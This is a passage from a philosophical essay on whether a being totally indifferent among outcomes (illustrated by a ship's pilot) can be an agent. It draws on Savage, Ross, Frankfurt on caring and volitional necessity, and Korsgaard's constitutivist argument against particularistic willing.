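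AI Impacts also gives a reason not to conclude too much from Shah's construction. An observer may be able to rationalise behaviour that is not coherent, because coherence depends on the person's actual preferences and beliefs. A traveller who pays an airline to fly her out and back ends where she started, with less money. She has not been cheated if she wanted the trip, but if she wanted only to be at home with her money, she made a mistake, even though some function rewards round trips. Likewise, whether the pilot is totally indifferent depends on facts about her, not on whether we can write down a constant function.

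### Why Savage required at least one preference

Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities in their lotteries as given. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage sought to derive an agent's probabilities, as well as her utilities, from her preferences. To do this, he needed to exclude total indifference, so his fifth postulate, P5, requires that the agent strictly prefer at least one outcome to another.

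Savage inferred degrees of belief from preferences between bets. Suppose we want to know whether the pilot thinks fog is more likely tomorrow than a clear sky. We offer her a choice between winning €100 if there is fog and winning €100 if the sky is clear, with nothing if she loses. If she prefers to bet on fog, she thinks fog is more likely. Another of his postulates ensures that the answer doesn't depend on which prize we use, as long as she would rather win it than not.

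We can see what goes wrong without such a prize by working out the value of a bet. Let *x* be the outcome if she wins, *y* the outcome if she loses, and *p* her probability of winning. The bet's expected utility is

*p* · *u*(*x*) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*y*) = *u*(*y*) + *p* · [*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)].

Her probability *p* multiplies the difference in utility between the prizes, so if *u*(*x*) = *u*(*y*), the bracket is zero and *p* has no effect. A totally indifferent pilot therefore ranks all bets equally, whatever weather she expects. If we inferred her beliefs from these ties, we would have to conclude that she thinks fog is exactly as likely as a clear sky, and a certainty as likely as an impossibility.

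P5 is therefore a condition for measuring beliefs in Savage's way, but not necessarily for having them. If the pilot is surprised to wake up to a clear sky, or infers from the forecast that the ferries will be late, it is natural to say that she expected fog. But some philosophers think that a degree of belief is just a disposition to bet or otherwise act in pursuit of what one wants. On that view she has no degrees of belief, and it is very hard to see how she could intend to reach harbour five, since she could not believe that turning the helm would take her there.

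### Being unsure whether anything matters

The pilot discussed so far is in fact indifferent. A separate question is what someone should do if she suspects that she *ought* to be indifferent, because no option is really better than any other.

Ross (2006), in *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, argues that she can set this possibility aside when deciding what to do, however probable it is. Suppose the pilot comes across a man in the water. She is 99% confident that nothing matters, in which case rescuing him and sailing past have the same value, *c*. She gives the remaining 1% to a view on which rescuing him is worth 10 and sailing past is worth 0. The expected values are:

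- rescue: 0.99*c* + 0.01 × 10 = 0.99*c* + 0.1
- sail past: 0.99*c* + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99*c*

Rescue comes out ahead by 0.1, whatever *c* is. If she were 99.99% confident that nothing matters, rescue would still be ahead by 0.001. Ross compares theories by their probability and by their *disparity*, which is the value of the best option minus the average value of the others. A theory on which all options tie has a disparity of zero, so it can't affect the decision. This argument gives the pilot a reason to act as if the man's life matters, but no reason to believe that it does.

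One objection is that the argument works only if someone who thinks nothing matters considers all options equally good. She might instead think that options have no value, not even zero, and so can't be compared. Then there is no *c* to put in the sums. The expected value of each option is 1% of a number plus 99% of something undefined, and even a very small probability that nothing matters would make the expected value undefined.

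The pilot could try to avoid sums by following the rule that one option beats another if some view she takes seriously ranks it higher and none ranks it lower. This rule would still require her to rescue the man, but it can produce a cycle. Suppose she has three options, *A*, *B* and *C*, and takes three views seriously. Each view compares only two of the options. The first ranks *A* above *B*, the second ranks *B* above *C*, and the third ranks *C* above *A*. By her rule, *A* beats *B*, *B* beats *C*, and *C* beats *A*. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, treats cyclicity as one of the problems facing dominance reasoning about moral nihilism.

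Replacing the gaps with ties removes this problem. A view that ranked *A* above *B* but tied *C* with both would not be transitive, so the views that make up the circle could not exist. The possibility that all options tie is therefore easier to set aside than the possibility that they can't be compared, although the pilot might struggle to say which of the two she had in mind.

Horton and Ross later proposed, in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, a theory meant to handle views that leave some comparisons indeterminate. On their theory, an option is permissible if it maximises expected utility relative to some permissible set of preferences. This seems to avoid the undefined sums, since each set of preferences supplies its own numbers. But if total indifference is among the permissible sets, every option is permissible, including sailing past the man.

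None of this is likely to move a pilot who is already totally indifferent. She might be certain that the man's life matters and still not care whether he drowns. Whether she is then irrational depends on what rationality requires. If it requires only that she serve her own preferences, she can't be irrational, because every policy is optimal. Tarsney argues instead that the requirements of rationality come from an agent's beliefs about what is valuable, whatever she desires. On that view, she is irrational if she sails on instead of turning the boat around. But a log that floated past the man would not be irrational, so this criticism applies to her only if she is an agent.

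## Does an agent need things it could never bring itself to do?

A totally indifferent pilot might be willing to do anything. Harry Frankfurt thought such a person could not govern herself, because someone whose will has no limits has no definite self to do the governing. He developed this view over about thirty years, starting from the fact that people have desires about their own desires.

### Wantons

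In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) calls a desire to do something, such as smoke a cigarette, a first-order desire. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. He uses "will" for the first-order desire that moves someone to act. A woman may want a cigarette all day, but that desire isn't her will if her wish to stay healthy always keeps her from smoking.

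Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand them better. The physician wants to want the drug, but does not want the craving to make him take it. If he did, he would have what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, a desire that a particular first-order desire move him to act.

Frankfurt distinguishes a person, who has second-order volitions, from a "wanton", who has none. In a sentence quoted in *Frankfurt's Theory*, he writes that the wanton "does not care about his will". Suppose two smokers each want a cigarette and also want to be healthy. One wants to act on her desire for health, so she has failed at something when she lights up. The other is a wanton who doesn't care which desire he acts on, so he hasn't failed whether he smokes or not.

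The philosopher P. S. Greenspan describes a cat, Rambo, who sometimes comes at once when called, sometimes only moves his eyes and tail, and sometimes ignores the call. Rambo decides what to do, and one might even say he has reasons, such as wanting a stroke or not wanting his claws clipped. But he presumably has no view on whether he wants to be the kind of cat that comes when called. Greenspan also points out that a person can be a wanton about one matter, such as smoking, while keeping a general capacity to reflect on her motives.

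Frankfurt allowed that a wanton can reason and deliberate about how to get what he wants, as Piper notes in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*. Piper thinks the concept also applies beyond desires, since a principle or a conviction can move someone just as unselfconsciously. A man could keep every promise he made and still be a wanton if he never considered whether he wanted promises to move him.

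So wantons are agents, at least on the standard conception, and they have many preferences about outcomes. They are indifferent only about which of those preferences moves them to act. A totally indifferent pilot, unlike a wanton, has no preferences about outcomes.

### Flicking away a crumb

A well-known difficulty for the 1971 theory is that a second-order volition is itself a desire, so it is unclear why it should represent the person any more than the craving does. If it needs the backing of a third-order desire, that desire will need backing too. Frankfurt first answered that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively. Piper thought he relied too heavily on decisiveness. Davenport, in *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity*, suggests that Frankfurt probably turned to the notion of caring to avoid the regress.

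Frankfurt (2004), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, explains caring with the example of someone who idly feels like flicking a crumb off the table. She wants to do it and is content to let that desire move her. But she doesn't care about it, which means that she wouldn't mind if she stopped wanting to flick the crumb, not just that doing so is a low priority.

For Frankfurt, a person who cares about something wants it and also wants to go on wanting it, at least until she has got it. If the desire starts to fade, she treats this as a lapse and tries to revive it. For example, a man who cares about an old friend abroad may notice that he hasn't felt like writing for months. This bothers him, so he digs out some of the friend's letters. If he had only had an occasional desire to write, he would have let it go. Caring is a commitment to a desire, and it gives a person's will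 some continuity over time.

### What a being that cares about nothing would lose

Frankfurt then argues that if our response to the world were "utterly and uniformly flat", we would have no reason to care about anything. He thinks that things are important to people only because of what they already care about. Vitamins were important to the ancient Greeks, who had never heard of them, because the Greeks cared about their health. Nothing is important to a being that cares about nothing, so it can't reason its way into caring. It might still start to care, because Frankfurt thinks love needs no reasons and can be caused by anything.

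For Frankfurt, such a being could still have desires, and some of them might last a while, but it would also lose its part in shaping its own motives. In a passage that Moran (2007) quotes in *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love*, Frankfurt writes that in the succession of these desires "we ourselves would play no defining role". He adds that it is by caring that we "participate in our own agency".

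An agent could be intelligent even if there were nothing it could never bring itself to do. Frankfurt observes that when he tries to swat an insect, it generally escapes to somewhere harder to reach, adjusting its movements as it goes. He calls this intelligent behaviour, though the insect does not deliberate. People who could not reason would often satisfy their desires in the same way.

However, Frankfurt thinks such creatures have no reasons for what they do. Suppose a man who loves his son is horrified by a sudden desire to kill him. Firing a pistol would satisfy the desire, but Frankfurt denies that the man has even a weak reason to fire, because he rejects the desire and killing his son is not one of his goals. A goal, in this sense, requires a desire that one accepts. An animal that can neither accept nor reject its desires would have no goals, and so no reasons.

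In 2004 Frankfurt also claimed that without this ability to reflect we could not make decisions, since making up one's mind is something that a mind does to itself. In 1971, however, he wrote that members of other species make choices and that some appear to make decisions based on prior thought. The earlier view is easier to believe about O'Brien's cat, which broke off its hunt when it saw a dog. Neither view implies that the insect's escape merely happens to the insect.

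So if Frankfurt is right, a being that cares about nothing does not govern itself, but neither does a cat. Such a being is also not totally indifferent, since it may still prefer a table without crumbs, whereas the pilot has lost that kind of desire as well. She also lacks the inner harmony Frankfurt prizes (and links to Spinoza's idea of acquiescence to oneself), even though nothing in her conflicts with anything else. For him, this harmony is agreement between the desire that moves someone and the desire by which she wants to be moved, and the pilot has no desires.

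### The unthinkable

From the 1980s, Frankfurt increasingly emphasized what people cannot bring themselves to do. In one of his examples, a mother concludes after careful thought that it would be best to give up her child for adoption, and she decides to do it. When the time comes to hand the child over, she finds that she can't. Nobody is holding her back, and she has not changed her mind about what would be best.

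Frankfurt calls being unable to bring oneself to do something volitional necessity. *Alternative Possibilities, Volitional Necessities, and Character Setting* uses the term for cases in which someone can take only one course because all the others are unthinkable to her.

A phobia can also make an action impossible. A man who is terrified of water may be unable to board a boat, however much he wants to visit his sister on an island. But he gives in to the fear unwillingly and would be glad to lose it. Love also limits what a person can will, but according to Frankfurt these limits are different because the lover's own will imposes them and he cannot help supporting them wholeheartedly.

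Frankfurt thinks some limits of this kind are part of being rational. David Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Frankfurt agrees that this preference breaks no rule of logic, but says that anyone who had it would be crazy. In his view, a rational person could not make that choice, and something would already be wrong with her if she had to think it over before deciding against it.

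By this standard, a totally indifferent pilot is volitionally irrational, because she would as soon bring about the end of the world as a scratch. Frankfurt says that ordinary people cannot be wholly indifferent to certain things, including staying alive, avoiding crippling injury, having some contact with others, and being free from chronic suffering and endless boredom. But he grants that someone might conceivably "not care a bit" about any of them. Such indifference involves no contradiction, and no argument could correct it. He treats a person who *loved* death or misery for its own sake as having a deformed will, not a mistaken belief.

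Frankfurt says that Hume's madman has a defect that affects how he is disposed "to choose and to act", and that the madman would carry out his terrible choice *voluntarily*. So by Frankfurt's own description, the madman lacks one of the most basic limits on the will and still acts.

### Why a will might need limits

What, then, are the limits supposed to be for? *On the Necessity of Ideals*, an essay Frankfurt first published in 1993, begins with the value that modern societies place on having options. Technology and better management have multiplied what people can do, while ethical and social restrictions on what they may do have weakened. Frankfurt worries about where this leads if it goes far enough. Together with *Rationality and the Unthinkable*, from 1988, and the 2004 lectures, the essay yields roughly this argument:

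1. To govern herself, a person must choose on the basis of priorities that are her own.
2. Suppose that nothing limits what she can will. Then she can replace any of her priorities simply by deciding to.
3. To decide which priorities to have, she needs something to go by. But whatever she goes by is also something she could replace at will.
4. So her choice of priorities is arbitrary in the end, because nothing about her settles it.
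5. A will that could just as well take any other shape has no definite character. There is nobody in particular whose priorities these are.
6. There is therefore no self to do the governing. To govern herself, she needs some limits that she cannot remove just by choosing to.
7. The limits must come from her own will, or they would only be obstacles. Love and other deep cares can supply such limits.

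In steps 3 and 4, a person with no fixed priorities faces a problem like that of Buridan's ass, except that she has to decide what to want and has no basis for deciding. When the pilot picked harbour five, she could rely on her wish to land a cargo, but this person has no comparable wish to rely on. She might still pick a priority arbitrarily, as a shopper picks one of several identical tins, but it would be hard to call the result self-governance.

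Step 5 is the weakest. It moves from the claim that a will *could* have any character to the claim that it has none. A woman who has cared about her garden for forty years surely has a definite character in that respect, even if she could decide tomorrow to stop caring. Frankfurt could answer that her care is no help if she starts to wonder whether to keep it, because the care itself is then up for decision. This is a fair point if all her cares are in question at once. But people usually question one care while taking the others as settled, and the settled ones need not be ones they could *never* give up.

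The argument is also about self-governance from the start, so even if every step is sound, it does not show that a being without limits cannot act.

### Refusing to lie while accepting every outcome

A limit on the will concerns what someone can bring herself to do, while indifference concerns how she ranks outcomes. The smuggler who would drown a witness to reach harbour two has a strong preference and perhaps no limits. Conversely, a pilot might accept any harbour, a fine, prison or a shipwreck, but be unable to bring herself to lie. If the harbourmaster asks what is in her hold, she tells him the truth, even though she is indifferent between being let in and being arrested.

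The mother's case shows the same separation in another way. She thinks adoption would turn out best, yet she can't go through with it. Her limit goes against her judgement of what is best, so it does not come from that judgement.

If a self needs only limits, the truthful pilot could have a self. But Frankfurt's limits come from caring, and caring seems to involve preferences about outcomes. He describes love as concern for the existence and the good of what one loves. The lover benefits when it flourishes and suffers when it is harmed. A mother who loves her child cannot be indifferent between the child's health and its death, whatever else she is willing to accept.

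The truthful pilot might escape this if she cares only about *not lying*, and not about how much truth there is in the world. But caring about something, in Frankfurt's sense, includes wanting to go on wanting it. She would have to prefer futures in which she still wants to be truthful over futures in which that desire has faded. That is a preference about how things turn out, so she would no longer be totally indifferent. She could try to avoid this by making a practice of trying to revive the desire whenever it fades, without minding whether she succeeds, but then it is hard to see what she would be trying to do.

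If that is right, a totally indifferent being cannot care about anything in Frankfurt's sense. It might still be unable to lie, but it would be neither glad nor sorry about this. The inability would just be a fact about how the being behaves, like the fact that some dogs will not bite. It would not be a compulsion like the phobia, because the being would not want to be rid of it, nor a volitional necessity, because the being would not endorse it.

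Davenport raises a related case, the "willful wanton", who cares about staying spontaneous and will not let any ordinary human goal define him. If he found it unthinkable to give up this project, his loyalty to it might seem to give him the integrity that Frankfurt thinks wantons lack. Davenport thinks the best reply is that the project is not worth caring about, but Frankfurt can't say this, because he thinks nothing is worth caring about independently of what people care about. A pilot might likewise be devoted to favouring no future over any other. She would have a self by Frankfurt's standard, but her indifference would be incomplete, since she would prefer the futures in which she stayed indifferent.

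### Whose limits are they?

The mother is a harder case for Frankfurt than she first appears. She could not do what she had decided to do, and someone could take this as a failure of self-governance, much like that of a smoker who resolves to quit and then lights up.

Gary Watson's distinction between three sources of motivation helps to state the problem. According to Metapsychology's *Agency and Answerability*, these are forces that do not depend on what one cares about or endorses, what one cares about, and what one values or endorses as a principle or end. They can conflict. The man with the phobia is subject to a force of the first kind that conflicts with both what he cares about and what he endorses. In the mother's case, what she cares about prevails over what she endorses. If her considered judgement determines where she herself stands, then her love has prevailed over her own position.

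Frankfurt replied that Watson's picture of human agency is too evaluative. For him, what a person really wants depends on her will, and her judgement about what would be best can be a poor guide to it. The mother may have discovered at the last moment that she did not really want to give up the child. This is plausible for some mothers, but another might keep trying for weeks and be ashamed each time she failed. Davenport accordingly distinguishes a weaker volitional necessity, which a person can try to oppose, from a stronger one that she cannot even try to undermine, and he places the mother under the weaker kind. Yet in his 2004 lectures, Frankfurt defines the necessities of love by the lover's wholehearted support for them, and stipulates that lovers are never in conflict. The mother, the most famous example of volitional necessity, therefore fits his later account badly.

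Piper makes a similar point about utilitarians, who hold that one should always do whatever produces the most well-being. In theory they must be ready to do anything, and to give up any other commitment, if well-being requires it. Frankfurt thought a utilitarian could still be wholehearted about her commitments if she firmly expected never to have to abandon them. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, objects that anyone who expects this so firmly has not taken the risk of being wrong seriously enough, so her wholeheartedness is unjustified.

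Frankfurt also thought that the utilitarian might find the act unthinkable when the time came. Piper answers that this would prove only that she was wrong to believe she would do anything for utility, not that she had integrity. Piper seems right, because an inability she never knew about and would disown does little to show that she governs herself, although it does show that her will had more definite limits than she supposed.

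It can be hard to tell whether anyone has reached such a limit, because a refusal looks the same whether the person found the act unthinkable or only very difficult. Frankfurt mentions American military officers who refused to launch nuclear missiles when they believed the order was real, and he takes them to have found it unthinkable. Davenport suggests that they may only have found it much more difficult than they expected, especially when they could not be certain that the country was under attack.

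People also betray what they love. *Betrayal of Love and Volitional Necessity* argues that Frankfurt's account cannot accommodate this on either of two readings of the necessity that love imposes. If a father who loves his daughter sells her secrets to a newspaper, his love evidently did not make the betrayal impossible. Frankfurt accepts that such betrayals happen, through "a shallow indulgence", and in *The Reasons of Love* he says that love's necessity is rarely absolute. But then most of the limits in step 7 are only strong resistances, and someone who usually resists but sometimes gives way may have as definite a character as step 5 requires.

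David Velleman doubts that there is a self for the limits to define. The essays in Velleman (2020), *Self to Self*, share the thesis that "the self" does not refer to any single entity. In *Identification and Identity* (2002), he also suspects a regress. If a limit binds the mother only while she endorses it, she could withdraw her endorsement and the limit would disappear. If she cannot withdraw it, we can ask what makes that inability hers. Davenport thinks the regress rests on a confusion about where identifications get their authority. Frankfurt's answer would be that the lover's wholeheartedness needs no further approval, because nothing in him opposes it. This answer also requires only a will with some definite structure, not an inner entity called the self.

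Velleman's other complaint is harder to answer. He discusses Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father but disowned the hatred. Velleman thinks the disowning was part of the illness, and that the man needed to accept that he felt both. Frankfurt might say that a man in this state was never wholehearted. But Frankfurt himself describes how people put up "barriers of repression and inhibition" against desires they reject, sometimes without being aware of it, and this sounds much like what the Rat Man did.

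Moran likewise doubts that a life needs as much unity as Frankfurt wants. A person may care about tennis, global warming, her friends and her SUV without any theme connecting them. If two of her aims conflict, she may do well to live with both for a while, because she could find a way to reconcile them. Caring about less would remove the conflict, but Moran calls this a reduction of the self. A being that cared about nothing would have no inner conflict, but its self would be reduced as far as possible.

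### Coming to care without having to

Davenport accepts that a self needs commitments but denies that these must include any volitional necessities. Following Kant and Kierkegaard, he thinks people can form new cares through "projective motivation", generating a new motive in response to something that appears to justify it. This takes time, unlike a snap decision, and doesn't need to start from a desire or commitment the person already has.

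Suppose a woman reads that a nearby river is dying. She has never thought about it before, but she sees that it is worth saving. She goes to a meeting, learns the names of the fish, gives up her Saturdays, and after a year would be miserable if the river died. At every stage she could have brought herself to stop, but her care was not arbitrary, because she had reasons for it. If this is possible, step 4 is false. An agent may be free to take up any of a wide range of priorities and still have a basis for choosing among them.

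Frankfurt would say that the river could give her a reason only if it was connected to something she already cared about. He argues that a thing is important only if it makes an important difference. To show that this difference is important, we would need to find another important difference that it makes, and so on. He thinks the series can end only at something that somebody cares about.

Moran replies that every inquiry has to start from something. Scientists begin with beliefs they have not proved and can still correct them later. Similarly, we may have to begin with what we care about without being confined to it. This is a good reply for people who already care about something, but it does not help a being that cares about nothing, since it has no starting point to revise.

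Davenport's theory offers such a being a way out of its indifference. If it can recognise that something is valuable without already wanting it, a totally indifferent pilot could see that the man in the water was worth saving and begin to care about him. Davenport holds that she needs no earlier want to form this motive, because the man's apparent value can be enough to prompt it. On Frankfurt's view, she might recognise that other people value the man's life, but this would give her no reason to turn the boat, and she would stay indifferent until something happened to make her care.

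## Does choosing anything commit the agent to a principle?

For Frankfurt, only what a person cares about can bind her, so nothing binds someone who cares about nothing. Korsgaard (2022) argues in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, first published in 1999, that choosing anything commits a person to a general principle, even if she cares about nothing. If this is right, either the pilot took on a principle when she steered for harbour five, or she never really chose to go there.

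### Good houses and bad houses

Philosophers call views like this constitutivism. Michael Smith, himself a constitutivist, defines it as the view that we can derive an account of our reasons for action "from abstract premises about the nature of action and agency" (quoted in Baiasu 2016, *Constitutivism and Transcendental Practical Philosophy*). The view is attractive because even a sceptic who doubts that she has reason to do anything in particular will usually admit that she acts. If acting brings reasons with it, she must also accept that she has reasons. Critics find this suspiciously easy, and Eric Wiland compares it to pulling rabbits out of hats.

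A constitutive standard is one that a thing must meet, at least in part, to be the kind of thing it is. Korsgaard's example is a house. A house is a shelter for living in, so a good one has sealed corners, a watertight roof and rooms high enough to stand up in. A mansion that blocks the neighbourhood's view of the lake may be bad for the neighbours, but that doesn't make it a bad house. A builder who doesn't mind annoying people can ignore complaints about the view, but she can't ignore the roof in the same way, because a building that falls too far below the standard for houses isn't a house.

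Korsgaard concludes that even the most careless builder must be trying to build a good house, since there is no other way to try to build a house. Building a bad house is the same activity done badly. Even a swindler who wants the house to stand only until he is paid has to consult the standard for a good house to know how far he can fall short of it.

She thinks actions have constitutive standards too. An action, unlike a blush or a spasm, has an author. We attribute it to the whole person, not to something at work inside her. Similarly, when a Spartan attacks an Athenian, Sparta has gone to war only if he is a soldier acting under the direction of its rulers. Following Plato, Korsgaard thinks a person has a constitution much as a city does. Appetite makes a proposal, reason accepts or rejects it, and a third part, spirit, carries out the decision. What a person does is her action when it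 comes from this whole arrangement. Korsgaard contrasts this with the familiar picture of reason and passion as two forces fighting for control, which leaves it unclear who is supposed to choose between them.

Constitutivists disagree about what the standards are. Smith holds that an agent's function is to realise its desires. He argues that to do this as well as possible, an agent must know the world, reason well about means, and also want to help other agents and not interfere with them. The totally indifferent pilot has no desires, so she never fails to realise one, but she also lacks the desires that Smith thinks an ideal agent must have. On his account, she is therefore a poor agent, if she is an agent at all.

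### Efficacy and autonomy

In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard holds that to act is to make yourself the cause of some end. In *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a review of the book, Garnett (2011) explains how Korsgaard derives two requirements from this claim.

**Efficacy** means being the *cause* of your end, which requires taking some suitable means to it. Korsgaard identifies this requirement with Kant's hypothetical imperative, which other philosophers call the instrumental principle.

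**Autonomy.** For *you* to be the cause, what you do must come from your own activity and not from a force at work in you. She identifies this requirement with Kant's categorical imperative, which tells us to act only on maxims we can will as universal laws. A maxim pairs an act with its end, as in "I will turn to port in order to reach harbour five."

The categorical imperative requires very little at this stage of the argument, though it sounds like a moral rule. As Garnett reads it, if you think an act is worth doing for some end, you must think the same in all relevantly similar circumstances. In Korsgaard's example, you and I want the same object. If I think I have a reason to shoot you to get it, consistency may commit me to thinking that you have a reason to shoot me. I can accept that and still try to shoot first. To rule this out, Korsgaard needs a stronger principle, which she calls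 the moral law, and a further argument that reasons are public, so that yours have force for me too.

Only the weaker principle matters for the pilot. On Korsgaard's account, a being must be able to meet it to be an agent, but an agent that meets it might still not be a decent one.

### The argument against particularistic willing

To show that a reason must apply beyond the case at hand, Korsgaard imagines someone for whom it does not. This person wills a maxim for exactly one occasion, with no implications for any other, and then discards it without needing a reason to change her mind. Korsgaard calls this *particularistic willing* and argues that it is impossible.

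Korsgaard allows very specific maxims. "I will turn to port when the wind is in the east, the tide is falling and the mail is late" is universal if it applies to every case of exactly that kind. The agent also doesn't have to foresee every exception. We believe that striking a match produces a flame, and if a match fails to light, we look for a cause such as wind or damp. Similarly, someone may take her wish to be a doctor as a sufficient reason to become one, realise that this would not work if everybody did it, and add to her maxim that society needs doctors. Korsgaard calls such maxims provisionally universal, meaning that we have to revise them when we find an exception.

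The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. To act, a self-conscious being must regard herself as the cause of what she does.
2. Suppose she wants to do A and wants to do B, and cannot do both. If she just waited to see which desire won, she would be a spectator. To regard the choice as her own work, she must identify with the principle on which she chose, which means taking that principle to represent her.
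3. Someone who wills particularistically has no principle that reaches beyond the present occasion. She has only the incentive that moves her, meaning whatever it is about the object that attracts her.
4. She cannot even treat this incentive as one of a kind. If she followed it *because she was inclined to*, she would have a reason that applied to all her inclinations, and so a universal one.
5. She must therefore identify completely with this one incentive, and nothing distinguishes her from it.
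6. A moment later, another incentive takes its place. No person persists through these changes, only "a series, a mere heap, of unrelated impulses".
7. So particularistic willing is not willing at all, and anyone who wills anything wills it universally.

The totally indifferent pilot isn't a heap of this kind because she has no impulses, since even an idle urge would be a preference. In Korsgaard's model, her appetite never makes a proposal, so her reason has nothing to accept or reject. If she isn't an agent, it must be for a reason other than the one in this argument.

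A proposal might still reach the pilot from outside. Kant, on Korsgaard's reading, thinks that something always has to suggest an action to us, even when we act from duty. If a passenger suggested harbour five and later harbour two, the pilot could agree both times on the principle of doing whatever anybody proposes. This would be a poor principle for running a boat, but she would still be acting on a principle.

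### Is "accept whatever comes" a principle?

Korsgaard explicitly allows for principles about this weak. Someone whose maxim is "I will do whatever I am inclined to do" has adopted a universal principle, that of "treating his inclinations as such as reasons" (quoted in Garnett). She identifies this person with the "democratic" soul in Plato's *Republic*, which hands control to one desire after another as if by lot.

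Korsgaard's modern example is Jeremy, a student who sits down to prepare for an exam. He feels restless and goes for a walk. A book in a shop window catches his eye, but before he can look at it he meets a friend, who invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without the beer, in too much pain to study. Korsgaard says that choosing by lot differs only minimally from not choosing at all, but that minimal difference makes Jeremy an agent, though a poor one.

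If "follow whatever inclination comes" is a principle, "accept whatever comes" might seem to be one too. It depends on what accepting involves.

Accepting every possible future might be a rule of conduct, "never resist what happens". A pilot who lives by this rule keeps her hands off the helm when the tide carries her toward the rocks. The rule covers every voyage and forbids steering away, so it easily passes Korsgaard's test. She is stricter than most pilots, since she refuses to do something ordinary.

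"Accept whatever comes" could also express a ranking, "every outcome is as good as every other". This ranking is completely universal, but it isn't a principle of choice, because in step 2 the agent identifies with something that favours A over B, and the ranking favours neither. To choose harbour five, the pilot needs a further rule, such as "when nothing favours any course, take the one furthest to the left". With that rule she can settle every choice on a general principle without ranking any outcome above another. So, in theory, total indifference about outcomes is compatible with the autonomy requirement.

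It is harder to say whether the rule is really *her* principle. According to Korsgaard, someone who wills particularistically can drop a maxim without a reason. The pilot has no more reason to go left than right. If she would switch tomorrow for no reason, she willed only today's turn, however general her wording. If she would keep the rule until she found a reason to drop it, she might keep it for the rest of her life, since her ranking will never give her one. In either case she ranks all outcomes as equal and goes left today, so neither her ranking nor today's choice shows whether the rule is her principle.

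Finally, accepting may just mean being at peace with whatever happens. In Korsgaard's discussion of torture, a just person may resolve never to betray a fugitive and then break on the rack. She was still committed to justice, and her failure does not show that the commitment was conditional. Korsgaard thinks nobody can decide in advance to be just *unless things get too rough*, because someone who made that resolution and then held out would, absurdly, have failed to keep it. A person can therefore hold a principle without reservation while accepting that she may fail at it, and this kind of acceptance does not damage her agency. It is much less clear that a pilot who does not care whether she keeps or loses her principle holds it at all.

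In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard made a related point about practical identities, the descriptions under which a person values herself, such as being a mother or a Capulet. These can change; falling in love with a Montague, for example, may make being a Capulet seem unimportant. But Korsgaard warns, in a passage Baiasu quotes, that someone with no such identity will stop seeing herself as having reasons to choose one action over another, or even to go on living.

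That sounds like a fair prediction about the totally indifferent pilot. If being a pilot means nothing to her, she won't stay just because pilots don't abandon their passengers. But ceasing to recognize reasons is not obviously the same as losing the capacity to act. Korsgaard uses "humanity" to mean a person's nature as a reflective animal that needs reasons. Baiasu points out that, on Korsgaard's own view, a person may fail to value her humanity and still have the capacity for reflection and agency.

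### A being with no ends

Under the efficacy requirement, whoever wills an end must take the means to it. If the pilot wills no end, she can't break this rule, but only because she has no end to take the means to. Korsgaard holds that to act is to make oneself the cause of an end, so a being that never willed an end would not be acting at all, and therefore could not be acting irrationally.

In an earlier essay, *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard (2008) argues that we can be required to take the means to our ends (the instrumental principle) only if reason also requires us to have certain ends. If so, someone who thinks that reason requires no ends can't keep the instrumental principle as a modest part of rationality that even a thoroughly indifferent being would have to respect.

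The pilot seems to will an end once she has picked harbour five. She turns the helm to port because harbour five lies that way. But if she wanders off toward harbour three an hour later, either she still wills harbour five and is failing to take the means, or she now wills harbour three and is making no mistake. Garnett notes the same thing about Jeremy, who never violates the instrumental principle because each time a new desire becomes strongest, he gives up his old end before failing to pursue it.

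A principle does not restrict an agent much if she can always satisfy it by changing her end. It has force only if something keeps an end in place while she is not pursuing it. For most people, wanting the end does this. The pilot would need something else, perhaps norms like those Bratman thinks govern plans.

### Identifying with a single desire

Step 5 of Korsgaard's argument assumes that a person who identifies with a particular incentive is no longer distinct from it. Garnett doubts this, citing Frankfurt's example of a mother who could not bring herself to give up her child. She acts on her desire to keep the child, and she wants that desire to move her. Her decision involves no general principle, yet it seems deeply expressive of who she is.

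Korsgaard foresaw an objection like this. She imagines a particularistic willer who tries to keep himself separate from his incentives by thinking about each one, "I am the one who acts on *that* incentive." She replies that since he cannot classify the incentive, "that" can mean only "the one I am acting on now". He is thinking only that he is acting on the incentive he is acting on, so he learns nothing about himself.

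Garnett answers that people can classify a desire without wanting everything in the class. A small child may know that his blanket is a blanket and still want only that one, and not an exact copy of it. Similarly, the mother can think of her desire in general terms, as a desire to keep a child, without willing that other mothers act on theirs or that she act on a similar one in future.

Korsgaard might say that the mother has stopped reflecting too early. If she stepped back from her desire, she would see it as one more force within her and would have to ask whether to endorse it. But as Garnett points out, the mother could also step back from any principle she had adopted and see it the same way. To stop this regress, Korsgaard says that some principles are constitutive of choosing, so nobody needs a further reason to follow them. This may be true, but she cannot assume it here, because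 the argument against particularistic willing is supposed to prove it.

*Kantians Desire* (Pendlebury, 2025) describes critics who object to the image of stepping back from one's desires because it makes them look like alien impulses, unconnected to one's rational mind. Several of these critics suspect that Korsgaard does not really mean this. If our desires are already part of our rational outlook, then a person who identifies with one of them has not surrendered to something outside herself, and it is harder to see why she should vanish as an agent.

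Garnett's objection seems right, and it weakens the claim that every choice commits the agent to a general principle. But it doesn't help the pilot much. The mother can choose without a principle because she loves her child, while a totally indifferent being has no desire, particular or general, to identify with.

### How anyone manages to act badly

If following certain principles is part of acting, it seems nobody can act against them. Yet people deliberately cheat and steal all the time. Korsgaard finds this problem in Plato and Kant, both of whom she admires. Plato's Socrates says that completely unjust people can accomplish nothing, and Kant sometimes writes as if only good actions were free.

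She replies that a defective action is still an action, just as a leaky house is still a house. Her example is Harriet, whom she borrows from Jane Austen's *Emma* and places in a modern democracy. Harriet has a normal mind and full legal rights, but before every important decision she asks Emma what to do, and then does it. Harriet governs herself in the sense that nobody forces her, but she does it badly because she lets someone else's judgement rule her.

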